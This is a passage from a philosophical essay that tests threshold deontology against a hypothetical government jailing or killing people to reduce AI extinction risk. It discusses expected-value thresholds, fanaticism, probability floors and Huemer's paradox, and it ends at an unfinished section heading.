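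The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. Suppose a policy shifted one percentage point of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one. If the whole difference were due to the speed of progress, the policy would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.08 percentage points. But the panel did not forecast the effects of a policy, and a world where progress is slow because the science is hard may be safer than one where governments have forced it to slow down. Since most of these catastrophes would presumably leave survivors, the policy would lower the probability of extinction by even less.

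### From percentage points to lives

The shift in the detention case came to about eight million expected lives. This table gives the same calculation for other shifts, and its second row also includes people not yet born.

| Lives counted | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 0.1 points | Shift of 0.001 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 100 trillion future people as well | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 1 billion |

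The first row assumes that extinction would come soon enough to kill everyone now alive. If it came in the 2090s, most of today's adults would have died of other causes, and most of its victims would be people who haven't been born yet.

The second row uses the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three figures for the future population. This figure assumes that humanity stays on Earth and, if it avoids extinction now, lasts another million years with 10 billion lives in each century. Most of the "lives saved" are therefore lives that would otherwise never begin, and whether these count morally is a separate question. Greaves and MacAskill's main figure is ten billion times larger, at 10²⁴ future lives. Very unlikely scenarios can dominate such figures. For example, a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way would alone add 10³² expected lives.

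### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that many sums of this kind are far too large. One reason is that they treat a reduction in risk now as if it protected humanity for good. Jailing the researchers might help humanity survive this century, but people in each later century would face new dangers, from AI or something else. All 100 trillion future people will live only if humanity survives all 10,000 centuries.

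Suppose the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% in each century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next, a 64% chance of surviving the one after that, and so on. With 10 billion lives per century, the expected number of later lives is 10 billion × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …), or 40 billion. In general, when the risk per century is r, the sum in brackets is about (1 − r)/r.

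Thorstad's other main objection is that these calculations use the number of people the Earth could support instead of the number who will live. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and many demographers expect the population to start shrinking around the end of this century. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66 births per woman. In that case, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will be born from now on, even if nothing kills humanity off.

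| Assumption about later centuries | Expected future lives if humanity survives this century | Expected future lives gained from a shift of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| No further risk | 100 trillion | 100 billion |
| 0.1% risk per century | 10 trillion | 10 billion |
| 1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| 20% risk per century | 40 billion | 40 million |
| No further risk, but low birth rates | 20–30 billion | 20–30 million |

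The more dangerous the coming centuries are, the fewer future lives we can expect to gain by surviving this one. This is surprising because people who want others to take extinction seriously often stress how dangerous those centuries will be. Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks the risk is high now can defend the enormous totals of future lives only by assuming that the risk will soon fall very low and stay there. He calls this assumption the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it.

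His critics reply that we don't need to be confident in that hypothesis. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, argues that he gives too little weight to uncertainty about which model is right. Suppose we are 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century, but think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to almost nothing. The 1% chance alone adds a trillion expected lives (1% of 100 trillion), 25 times as many as the 40 billion in the table. The effect is even stronger with larger populations, such as the 10⁵² people in one estimate that *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* mentions.

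The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but the total comes almost entirely from a scenario we think is very unlikely. If the chance of that scenario were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total would be about 20 times smaller, and we have little basis for choosing between those two numbers. The figure of 8 million living people depends much less on such choices. Dangers in later centuries and falling birth rates don't affect how many people are alive today, though the figure would be slightly lower if some other disaster might kill them first.

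### Can anyone measure a shift of 0.1 points?

Doctors can find out whether a drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 9.9% by giving it to enough patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 1.4 million patients taking the drug and another 1.4 million not taking it. There is only one humanity, and it has never gone extinct, so no experiment of this kind can measure how much an action changes the probability of extinction.

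Forecasts can't fill the gap, because their uncertainty is much larger than the shift in the detention case. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts' median of 3% in the 2022 tournament had a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* raises its writer's estimate from 3.38% a year earlier, an increase about 140 times as large as the shift. It attributes the increase partly to new views about AI, but describes a change in method as more fundamental.

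We could still estimate how much a measure changes the probability of extinction without knowing the total risk precisely. If we were sure that it removed 1% of the risk, and thought that the risk was between 1% and 20%, the reduction would be between 0.01 and 0.2 percentage points. That range is wide, but all of it is above zero. Engineers often judge a new safety device this way, without knowing exactly how dangerous the whole machine is. For AI, though, we don't know what share of the risk a measure removes either, and the measure could even increase the risk.

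Cappelen and colleagues give an example in which safety work makes extinction more likely. A serious AI accident might persuade the world to ban dangerous research, so work that prevents such accidents could make a ban less likely. They don't conclude that we should allow accidents, but those who expect a ban to prevent extinction have to take this effect into account.

AI researchers are also divided about whether it would be better to slow AI down. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The question was about humanity's prospects in general, so someone could prefer faster progress because it would improve medicine, yet still think it makes extinction more likely. But the answers hardly support assuming that a pause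 would help.

In the detention case, the pause might give people time to make AI safer. But some of the jailed researchers might have been about to find a way to control it, and less careful developers elsewhere might take the lead during the pause. Thorstad adds that if earlier calculations left out several considerations that change the answer by orders of magnitude, they probably left out others that nobody has thought of yet.

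An expected shift of 0.1 points could therefore be the net result of much larger possible effects in both directions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the detention lowers the probability of extinction by 0.5 points and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected shift is a reduction of 0.1 points (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5). If the 60% should have been 50%, the expected shift is zero. If it should have been 45%, the government's jailing of 1,000 innocent people would raise the probability of extinction by an expected 0.05 points.

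## If the threshold counts expected lives, does extinction risk always cross it?

A threshold deontologist needs a rule for acts that may fail. The simplest one multiplies the number of lives at stake by the chance of saving them and compares the result with the threshold. On this rule, an expected-value threshold, an act that infringes a right is permissible only if

s × N ≥ R × H

The terms stand for the following:

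- s is the probability shift, written as a fraction (0.1 percentage points is 0.001).
- N is the number of lives at stake.
- R is the threshold ratio, the number of lives an act must save for each life it takes.
- H is the harm to the victims, measured in lives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a natural way to derive such a rule. Suppose a theory allows killing an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. We can model the theory by treating killing as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die, and then calculating expected value as usual.

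### How small a shift is enough?

In the variant of the detention case where the government kills one person, s is 0.001, N is 8 billion and H is 1. If R is 1,000, the killing must save 1,000 expected lives to meet the threshold. It saves 8 million, 8,000 times that number. The break-even shift is 1,000 divided by 8 billion, or one in 8 million (0.0000125 percentage points).

Jailing the 1,000 researchers, which counted earlier as 20 deaths, also crosses the threshold easily. It needs to reduce extinction risk by only 0.00025 percentage points to reach the threshold, and it reduces the risk by 400 times that amount.

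Even a much stricter ratio of a million to one would permit the killing, which saves eight times as many expected lives as that ratio requires. Only a ratio above 8 million to one would forbid it. But anyone who adopted that ratio would also have to rule out killing one person to save a million for certain, and would agree with absolutists about almost every case that philosophers discuss.

The break-even shift is even smaller if future people count. The table also includes two of the totals calculated earlier, 40 billion people if every later century has a 20% risk of extinction and 100 trillion if there is no later risk.

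| Lives counted | Break-even shift at 1,000 to 1 | Break-even shift at 1,000,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 0.0000125 points | 0.0125 points |
| 40 billion future people as well | 0.000002 points | 0.002 points |
| 100 trillion future people as well | 0.000000001 points | 0.000001 points |

Extinction risk does not always cross the threshold. The reduction that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to NASA's asteroid survey saves only about three expected lives among people alive today, far too few to justify killing anyone. But the reduction they expect from $1 billion of spending on AI safety is at least 80 times the reduction needed to justify one killing. If the benefit is proportional to the money, the rule would permit killing an innocent person if that were the only way to raise $12.5 million for AI safety.

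The rule also leaves a lot of room for error about the size of the shift but almost none about its direction. Suppose the killing, like the detention in the earlier example, could move the probability of extinction by 0.5 points in either direction. At 1,000 to 1, it is permissible once we are 50.00125% confident that it will lower the probability, and no forecaster can distinguish that level of confidence from 50%.

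### Does the theory collapse into consequentialism?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontology says that threshold deontology "threatens to collapse into a kind of consequentialism". This could mean that the theory gives the same verdicts as some form of consequentialism, that its constraints stop affecting decisions about extinction, or that it loses its deontological rationale. A theory could collapse in one of these ways without the others.

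#### The same verdicts

According to the entry, a sliding-scale threshold can perhaps be shown to give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent does. It credits this idea to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In *Objectivity and Position*, Sen (1992) questions the usual assumption among critics of consequentialism that a consequentialist must rank outcomes the same way whoever brought them about. Othello can't view Desdemona's death as other people can, because he strangled her. If people may treat their own wrongs as especially bad parts of an outcome, a consequentialist can agree that you should not commit one murder to prevent two murders by someone else.

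The expected-value threshold fits this description closely. If you count killing someone yourself as being as bad as 1,000 other deaths, then killing one person to lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points has an expected value of 8 million minus 1,000 lives. The formula permits the killing exactly when this total is zero or more.

Threshold deontology still differs from a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what you do yourself. The consequentialist would say you must kill whenever the weighted total is above zero, while a threshold deontologist might say only that you may. The two views can also disagree when you will murder five people tomorrow unless you murder one today. All six murders would be yours, so the extra weight applies equally to each, and under the weighted theory you must commit today's murder. Many deontologists would forbid it. To match them,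 a consequentialist would also have to give extra weight to what you do now.

With enough such adjustments, a consequentialist can copy the verdicts of almost any moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this consequentializing, which means ranking outcomes so that the acts with the best outcomes are the ones the original theory permits. This works even for absolutism. Suppose the value of saving lives never exceeds 100 units, however many lives we save, and killing an innocent person is worth minus 1,000. Someone who maximises expected value on this scale will never knowingly kill an innocent person. So if matching verdicts were enough to collapse a theory into consequentialism, absolutism would collapse too.

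Regan (1983), in *Against Evaluator Relativity*, a reply to an essay by Sen, points out that consequentialists are supposed to explain why an act is right by how good its consequences are. Suppose an official refuses to kill one person, and 500 others die as a result. A bystander may think that she acted rightly and also that 500 deaths are a worse outcome than one. He then can't say that she was right because the outcome was better. He could say that it was better from her point of view, but he doesn't share that evaluation. Regan uses a similar argument against one of three readings of Sen, and reaches the same conclusion about the other two. The obvious explanation of why the official was right is the deontologist's original one, that she had a duty not to kill.

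So the match in verdicts does little damage to threshold deontology.

#### Constraints that stop affecting decisions

Under an expected-value threshold, constraints still make some difference when extinction is at stake. It would be more damaging if they made none. To reduce extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, a simple consequentialist would be willing to kill up to 8 million people, whereas a threshold of 1,000 expected lives saved per person killed sets the limit at 8,000. The same ratio would let the government jail up to 400,000 people for a year.

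These limits cap how many people the government may harm, but they don't protect any particular person. If the government killed an innocent person to lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that person would have grounds for complaint only if the government had killed more than 8,000 people, or if a milder method would have worked as well. If 100 trillion future people count, the limit rises to 100 million.

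Threshold deontologists often reassure critics that real decisions hardly ever reach the threshold. Moore, whom Cook quotes, thinks that almost all of an interrogator's decisions, and perhaps all of them, will fall short of what would justify torturing an innocent person. This is plausible if the interrogator must be preventing a disaster that is plainly about to happen, but much less plausible if a one in 8 million chance of preventing extinction is enough. On the spending estimate above, anyone who awards large grants for AI safety regularly makes decisions of that size, so the threshold would then be relevant to their everyday work.

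Cook also quotes a stricter condition from Nagel, who would keep to absolutist restrictions unless the reasons for breaking them are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". An expected-value threshold still requires weighty reasons but not certain ones, because a large enough stake makes up for any lack of certainty. In decisions about extinction, constraints would therefore partly collapse. They would still limit the scale of the harm but would rarely rule out harming someone.

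#### Is it still deontology?

Smilansky (2003), in *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?*, objects to threshold deontology even when everyone knows what will happen. He imagines terrorists who will destroy a major city unless we punish an innocent person. He thinks punishing that person might be right, but that we can't decide to do it as deontologists, because a deontological constraint is by its nature overriding. Smilansky calls someone who lets constraints win in some cases and consequences in others a pluralist, whose "half-and-half" position combines two separate kinds of moral concern.

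Cook replies that the theory is nowhere near an even split between constraints and consequences. Constraints come first, and only very bad consequences can override them. Nagel's example of killing one person to prevent fifty deaths suggests that constraints have about fifty times the weight of consequences. Cook concedes that a ratio closer to 70:30 or 80:20 would be harder to defend as deontology. He also appeals to his view that some wrongness remains beyond the threshold.

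An expected-value threshold of 1,000 to 1 easily passes Cook's test if only weight matters, since it is twenty times as strict as Nagel's example. But Cook also says that only "morally disastrous consequences", such as the destruction of a major city, can override a constraint, and he has in mind catastrophes that an infringement would certainly prevent. At the break-even shift, the government would be killing someone despite a 99.99999% chance that this would prevent nothing, which is hard to describe as overriding a constraint only to prevent disaster.

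Smilansky's objection is partly about what to call the theory, and a theory that combines two kinds of concern could be true under either name. Cook's reply also seems right when outcomes are known. It is weaker for an expected-value threshold, because part of the reason for having constraints is that people should not lose their protection whenever a calculation favours harming them. They have much less of that protection if the calculation can depend on the seventh decimal place of a forecast.

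### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any moderate, certain one. More exactly, a fanatical theory holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some larger benefit such that having that probability of getting it is better than having the certain benefit. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, introduces the subject by asking whether we should make significant sacrifices to lower the chance of extremely bad outcomes "ever-so-slightly"; in the killing variant, the sacrifice is somebody else's life.

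An expected-value threshold is fanatical because it multiplies probabilities by numbers of lives, which have no upper limit. Suppose the chance of success is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). If the threshold is 1,000 expected lives saved for each person killed, you may still kill an innocent person when 10¹⁸ lives are at stake. If the threshold is a million, you may do so when 10²¹ lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the future population, 10²⁴, is larger than both numbers.

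*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas 2023) shows how a series of choices that each seem sensible can end in a gamble that is almost certain to fail. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for an unimaginably long time, and you die that night.

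Their conclusion is that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Recklessness: it recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of a vast one.
- Timidity: it sometimes lets you turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a slight fall in its probability.
- Non-transitivity: it allows that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

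Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism, so a deontologist who avoids it by ignoring small probabilities, or by capping the value of saving lives, has to accept one of the other drawbacks.

Accepting fanaticism has its own problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, with minimal further assumptions, a fanatical theory must rank some gambles above every one of their possible outcomes. Suppose you toss a coin until it lands heads. You save two people if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight if it happens on the third, and so on. The expected number of people saved is infinite (1 + 1 + 1 + …), but the number you actually save is certain to be finite. An expected-value threshold would permit killing any finite number of people for the chance to play.

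If only people alive today count, the worry about fanaticism doesn't affect decisions about AI. At most 8 billion lives are at stake, so if a killing must save at least 1,000 expected lives to be justified, reducing extinction risk by less than 0.0000125 percentage points can never justify one. The worry becomes practical when we also count enormous numbers of future people.

### Is one chance in a thousand too small?

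A shift of 0.1 percentage points gives the government one chance in 1,000 of saving humanity. People take much smaller probabilities seriously. *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, by Kokotajlo (2018), argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting and building safer nuclear reactors. But Kokotajlo considers it naive to say that reducing extinction risk should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

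Someone could reply that we wear seatbelts because of the risk over a lifetime, not the risk on one trip. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this view. It puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, and suggests that we wear a seatbelt on a particular drive as part of a general policy. The same reasoning can apply to extinction. Suppose the risk is 10% and 100 separate measures would each reduce it by 0.1 percentage points. If we refuse every measure because it achieves so little, the whole risk remains.

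So it would be a mistake to call the government fanatical for caring about a 0.1-point reduction in risk, but it doesn't follow that the government may kill to achieve it. Wearing a seatbelt is barely an inconvenience, whereas the killing takes another person's life, and a probability can be large enough to justify a precaution without being large enough to justify killing someone. The formula would also permit the killing for a reduction of one in 8 million or, if 100 trillion future people count, one in 100 billion. The charge of fanaticism becomes more plausible as the reduction shrinks towards those figures, but the formula gives the same verdict throughout.

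### The case for accepting the result

Many threshold deontologists would kill one innocent person to save a million people for certain. If they reject the killing variant, they need to explain why, because it saves eight times as many people in expectation. The table goes from the certain case to the killing variant in three steps. At each step, the probability of success falls to a tenth of its previous value, but the killing saves twenty times as many people if it works.

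| Probability of success | People saved if the killing works | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10% | 20 million | 2 million |
| 1% | 400 million | 4 million |
| 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million |

Anyone who accepts the killing in the top row and rejects it in the bottom row has to stop accepting it somewhere in between. They can't justify this by saying that the victim loses more in the lower rows, since the victim dies in every row, or that too few lives are at stake.

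A threshold deontologist can, however, refuse one of these steps and still accept every deal as good as the devil's. The devil multiplies the benefit by ten in exchange for a 0.1% fall in its probability. Starting from a million people saved for certain, three such exchanges would raise the number to a billion, with a 99.7% probability of success, and a fourth would require more people than there are on Earth. The steps in the table offer much worse terms, so Beckstead and Thomas's paradox does not by itself force a threshold deontologist to accept the bottom row.

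A stronger argument is based on each person's chance of survival. Suppose that a million people, picked at random from the world's population, will die unless you kill one innocent person. Nobody knows who the million are, so everyone has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one of them. Killing the innocent person improves everyone else's chance of survival by 0.0125 percentage points. In the killing variant, it improves by 0.1 percentage points. If people care about their own survival, everyone except the victim has more reason to want the killing in the variant than in this case. It is hard to see how the smaller benefit could justify taking a life if the larger one does not.

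The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar argument to support a form of fanaticism. It compares a certain benefit to one randomly chosen person with a small chance of giving everyone a slightly larger benefit. Each person has the same chance of benefiting under either option. The argument relies on the principle that an option is better if it gives every individual better prospects.

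A threshold deontologist could hold that a killing is justified by its actual outcome rather than by the prospects it gives people. When you save the randomly chosen million, a million people are alive because the victim died. In the killing variant, there is a 99.9% chance that the victim's death saves nobody. Contractualists, who think that right acts are those allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about a similar question. Some assess a principle by the prospects it gives each person, and others by how each person actually fares. On the second approach, the government would have to justify the killing by what it achieved, which would probably be nothing.

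That is a reason to treat the top and bottom rows of the table differently. But it also counts against the killing at 10%, where the victim will probably have died for nothing too, and many threshold deontologists may want to permit that killing. To use this reason only against the killing at 0.1%, they need to say how likely success has to be.

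## Must an act be likely to avert the catastrophe before it can override a right?

A threshold deontologist might want to permit killing one person when this is certain to save a million, but not when it gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone. One way to do this is to add a probability floor, a minimum probability that the catastrophe, or the chance of averting it, must meet before it can override a right, however many lives are at stake. An act that meets this minimum must still save enough expected lives to reach the theory's threshold.

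### Two kinds of floor

A floor can apply to the probability of the catastrophe (a catastrophe floor) or to how much the act changes that probability (a shift floor). Suppose the catastrophe floor is 1% and the shift floor is 1 percentage point. The detention case passes the catastrophe floor because extinction has a probability of 10%, but it fails the shift floor because jailing the researchers lowers that probability by only 0.1 percentage points.

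A catastrophe floor gives the researchers hardly any protection. Once the danger is probable enough to count, the floor sets no minimum on what the act must achieve, so a government could kill someone to lower the risk from 10% to 9.9999%. The floor can also forbid the more useful of two acts. It forbids killing one person to eliminate a 0.9% risk of extinction, which would save 72 million expected lives, but permits killing one person to lower a 10% risk by 0.01 percentage points, which would save only 800,000.

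A shift floor is a better response to the worry that the victim will probably have suffered for nothing. But that worry suggests a very high floor. If the victim's death must be more likely than not to save people, the floor is 50 percentage points. Nothing could then justify infringing a right to reduce a 10% risk of extinction, since even eliminating the risk would lower it by only 10 points. Someone who finds this too strict has to pick a lower number, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about probability thresholds in general, it is hard to give a principled reason for one number over another. Threshold deontologists would then have to justify two numbers, one for lives and one for probability.

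We could instead ask how likely the act is to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The torture in the bomb story scores nearly 100% on this measure and the detention scores 1%. But killing someone to remove a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would also score 100%, even though the killing would almost certainly be unnecessary.

### Risks that regulators ignore

Regulators already use probability floors, below which they call a risk "de minimis", or small enough to ignore. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) distinguishes tests of a simple probability from tests of an incremental probability, which is the difference between two simple probabilities. In its example, Jim has a 1% chance of getting cancer if he avoids a toxin and 1.01% if he doesn't, so the incremental probability is 1 in 10,000. A catastrophe floor tests a simple probability, and a shift floor tests an incremental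 one.

When Adler was writing, several American agencies used a cutoff of one in a million for the extra lifetime risk of cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, did not require anyone to clean up an inactive waste site if the risk to a heavily exposed person was below that. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for people living near a reactor came to a one-in-two-million chance per year of a prompt death from an accident.

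The shift in the detention case is large by these standards. It lowers each living person's risk of dying in an extinction by one in 1,000, which is 1,000 times the cutoff for waste sites. Requiring a shift of at least one in a million would therefore forbid neither the detention nor the killing variant. It would only raise the smallest shift that can justify killing one person from 0.0000125 to 0.0001 percentage points.

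These agencies were deciding which dangers deserve a response, not whether a danger justifies jailing innocent people. Adler doubts that the cutoffs make sense even for their original purpose. He argues that fully rational officials committed to doing the right thing would have little reason to ignore a risk merely because it is improbable. Ignoring small risks does save real officials some of their limited time, but he thinks nobody has worked out which cutoffs save enough to justify the mistakes they cause. In any case, saving time is a poor reason for a rule about jailing 1,000 innocent people.

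A better practical reason for a floor is Wonnell's worry that officials will use the theory to defend policies they already favour. A clear floor might restrain an official who relies on a doubtful estimate of a 0.1-point shift. But Adler points out that compliance with a numerical cutoff can be hard to check, because the risk assessment behind it is often open to dispute. An official who can inflate the estimated shift to 0.1 points can probably inflate it to 1 point if the floor requires it.

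### Barrington's objections

Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) criticises theories that ignore every possibility below a certain probability. Philosophers have often proposed such theories so that absolutists can permit ordinary acts, such as driving, that carry a tiny risk of killing someone. Requiring a minimum probability of success before an act can override a right means ignoring small chances of preventing deaths rather than of causing them, but the same objections may apply.

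In one of Barrington's cases, two military commanders, Boris and Doris, want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and killing civilians. Both commanders have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, but may ignore possibilities with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. He has to take the 0.4% risk into account, so he is not allowed to fire. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 people inside or one with 101. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.2%, so she may ignore both and fire.

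We can divide up extinction in the same way. A 10% risk might consist of twenty scenarios of 0.5% each, such as an engineered pandemic in one decade or a war between automated armies in the next. Each falls below a catastrophe floor of 1%, although extinction as a whole is far above it. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, adds that if we divide outcomes finely enough, every possible result of an act, good or bad, falls below the floor, and we have nothing left to base a decision on.

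We can avoid most of this trouble by looking at the total probability of killing or saving at least a certain number of people, however it comes about. Doris's missile has a 0.4% chance of killing at least 99 people, so she isn't permitted to fire either. The twenty scenarios count together as one 10% risk. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that more sophisticated ways of discounting small probabilities are open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave a person worse off.

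People who ignore small probabilities also ignore the differences between them. Barrington imagines a doctor whose vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Mixing in a certain chemical turns the vaccine bright pink and makes it 100 times as deadly. If the doctor ignores all risks below 1 in 500,000, he has no reason to prefer the safer dose. Setting the cutoff between the two risks would give the right answer, but the doctor would have to move it again whenever a safer vaccine arrived, and this could change how he ranks the old ones.

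Ignoring a small probability of harm also means ignoring the size of the harm. Suppose your chance of hitting someone on the way to work is small enough to ignore, but your car contains a device that will set off the world's nuclear weapons if you do. If you ignore the possibility of an accident, you have no more reason to leave this car at home than an ordinary one. You would even refuse a bet that pays $1 billion if the ignored possibility comes true and costs a penny if it doesn't, because you would consider only the loss of the penny.

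These objections are strong against treating small probabilities as zero, but much weaker against a floor that only limits what can override a right. With a shift floor of 1 point, a government could still spend money to lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 points, and could prefer this to lowering it by 0.01 points. The small chance of success would still be a reason to act, but it couldn't justify jailing somebody. Similarly, Brennan's minimum excludes headaches only from what can count towards justifying a killing.

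A shift floor, or minimum reduction in probability, creates a sudden jump in what is permitted, however. Suppose the floor is 1 percentage point and a killing must save at least 1,000 expected lives for each victim. The government may then kill up to 80,000 people to lower the probability of extinction by 1 point, but may not kill anyone, or even jail one researcher for a day, to lower it by 0.99 points. A lower floor for less serious infringements would soften the jump. But if we also lowered the floor for larger catastrophes, we would move back toward multiplying the probability by the number of lives.

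### A hundred small acts

Floors have a more serious problem with small acts that add up. Suppose a government can issue 100 detention orders, each of which would jail a different group of 1,000 researchers for a year and lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. A shift floor of 1 percentage point forbids each order. But together the orders would lower the probability from 10% to zero, so the same floor permits a single order that jails all 100,000 researchers.

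The same people go to jail and the same risk disappears either way, so it is hard to see why the number of orders should matter. The problem also arises in the original case. If each of the 1,000 researchers contributes equally to the 0.1-point shift, a floor of 0.05 points permits jailing them as a group but forbids jailing any one of them alone.

Replacing the floor with a gradual discount does not help. Suppose we square each shift before multiplying it by the number of lives. A shift of 10 points (0.1) then has a weight of 0.01, and a shift of 0.1 points (0.001) has a weight of 0.000001. The hundred orders have a total weight of 0.0001 if we judge them one at a time and 0.01 if we judge them together, which is 100 times as much. For the total to stay the same however we divide up the acts, the weight must rise in exact proportion to the shift. It does so under an expected-value threshold,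 which is one of the best arguments for that rule.

Defenders of a floor could reply that we should judge whole policies rather than single acts. The hundred orders would then pass as one policy. But a government could get almost any detention past the floor by bundling it with something more effective. A detention that lowers the probability by 0.01 points fails on its own but passes when bundled with a harmless measure that lowers it by 1 point. To prevent this, we would have to require each infringement to meet the floor by itself, which brings back the floor for single acts. It is also unclear what a government should do if it controls only one of the hundred measures and doesn't know whether other governments will carry out the rest.

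Alternatively, the floor could apply to what each group's sacrifice achieves. Each group's year in jail lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, whether the government issues one order or a hundred, so the rule forbids the orders both separately and together. This version is consistent, and it fits the idea that the government owes each victim a justification. But it is so strict that the government would have to accept a 10% risk of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths, rather than jail 100,000 people for a year.

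### Huemer's paradox

Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, argues that constraints cause a similar problem even when nothing is uncertain. In his example, Mary works in a prison where machines are torturing two innocent prisoners, A and B, with electric current. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials.

| What Mary does | Effect on Adam | Effect on Ben |
|---|---|---|
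| Turns the first dial | 1 unit more pain | 2 units less pain |
| Turns the second dial | 2 units less pain | 1 unit more pain |
| Turns both dials | 1 unit less pain | 1 unit less pain |

Nearly all deontologists think that you may not torture one innocent person to spare another somewhat greater pain. On this view, Mary may not turn the first dial or, once she has turned it, the second. But turning both leaves each prisoner in less pain and harms nobody else, so doing both seems permissible even though each act is wrong.

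The argument relies on two principles. One is that whether you may do something can't depend on whether we count it as one action or several. The other is that if it is wrong to do X, and wrong to do Y given that you do X, then it is wrong to do both. The words "given that you do X" are needed for cases like the following. Sam can defuse a bomb only by cutting a red wire and a blue wire at the same moment, and cutting just one would set it off. Cutting the blue wire alone would be wrong, but cutting it is right given that he also cuts the red one, so the principle doesn't imply that cutting both is wrong.

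A shift floor cannot be excused in this way. Each of the hundred detention orders falls below the floor whether or not the government issues the others, yet the floor permits all of them together. Together, the orders may even benefit everyone they harm, as Mary's dials do. If a year in jail is one-fiftieth as bad as death, it is as bad as a 2-percentage-point increase in the risk of dying. A single order therefore does that much harm to each researcher it jails, while lowering everyone's risk by only 0.1 points. If the government issues all 100 orders, each jailed researcher suffers the same harm, but their risk of dying falls by 10 points, assuming that extinction would have come within their lifetime. A hundred killings would not benefit their victims in this way, because the victims would not live to enjoy the safer world.

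#### Can deontologists escape it?

One possible reply is that Adam might consent to the first dial on condition that Mary also turns the second. But he might refuse on the grounds that nobody should be torturing him at all, even though he would rather Mary turn both dials than neither. Huemer compares him to someone who would rather be punched than shot by a mugger but consents to neither. If Mary needed consent and Adam refused, she would have to leave both prisoners in greater pain.

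The second dial might compensate Adam for the first, but Huemer answers that you may not compensate one victim at the expense of another. If you stole $100 from one person, you may not steal $50 from another, even if this would somehow let you repay the first in full.

Huemer finds it more promising to say that an act is not wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit everyone affected. He still thinks this exception is ad hoc, and he tests it with a case in which Adam is in more pain than Ben because of an earlier injury. Turning the only dial would hurt Ben but relieve twice as much pain for Adam. Mary can't remember whether she or another guard caused the injury. Huemer finds it implausible that she would have to find out before deciding, since the prisoners have the same rights either way. In another version, there are two dials, and Mary turns the first and then leaves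 her job. Ten years later, she happens to meet the same two prisoners in another prison and turns the second. Most deontologists would call both acts wrong, and Huemer sees no reason why shortening the gap to one second should change this.

But the ten-year version also changes what Mary intends. When she turns the first dial, she doesn't intend to turn the second, so she can't truthfully tell Adam that his extra pain is part of a plan that will leave him better off. If she intends to turn both from the start, she can truthfully tell each prisoner this. A deontologist could therefore judge the plan as a whole, as Cook does with the torture that saves 100 hostages, as long as every step contributes to the plan and the plan benefits everyone it harms. Whether Mary may turn the second dial would then depend on what she did and intended earlier, which she might have forgotten. That is awkward,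 but whether you have to meet someone for lunch can also depend on a promise you have forgotten.

Judging plans in this way could justify all 100 detention orders together, but not any single order or a hundred killings. Huemer concludes that consequentialism is the only natural way out, though he admits that it has unwelcome results, such as allowing a surgeon to kill one patient for the organs. An expected-value threshold would not remove his paradox. With it, we would reach the same verdict on the hundred orders however we divided them, but we still could not turn either dial alone, because each brings only twice as much relief as pain.

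### A ceiling on the value of saving lives

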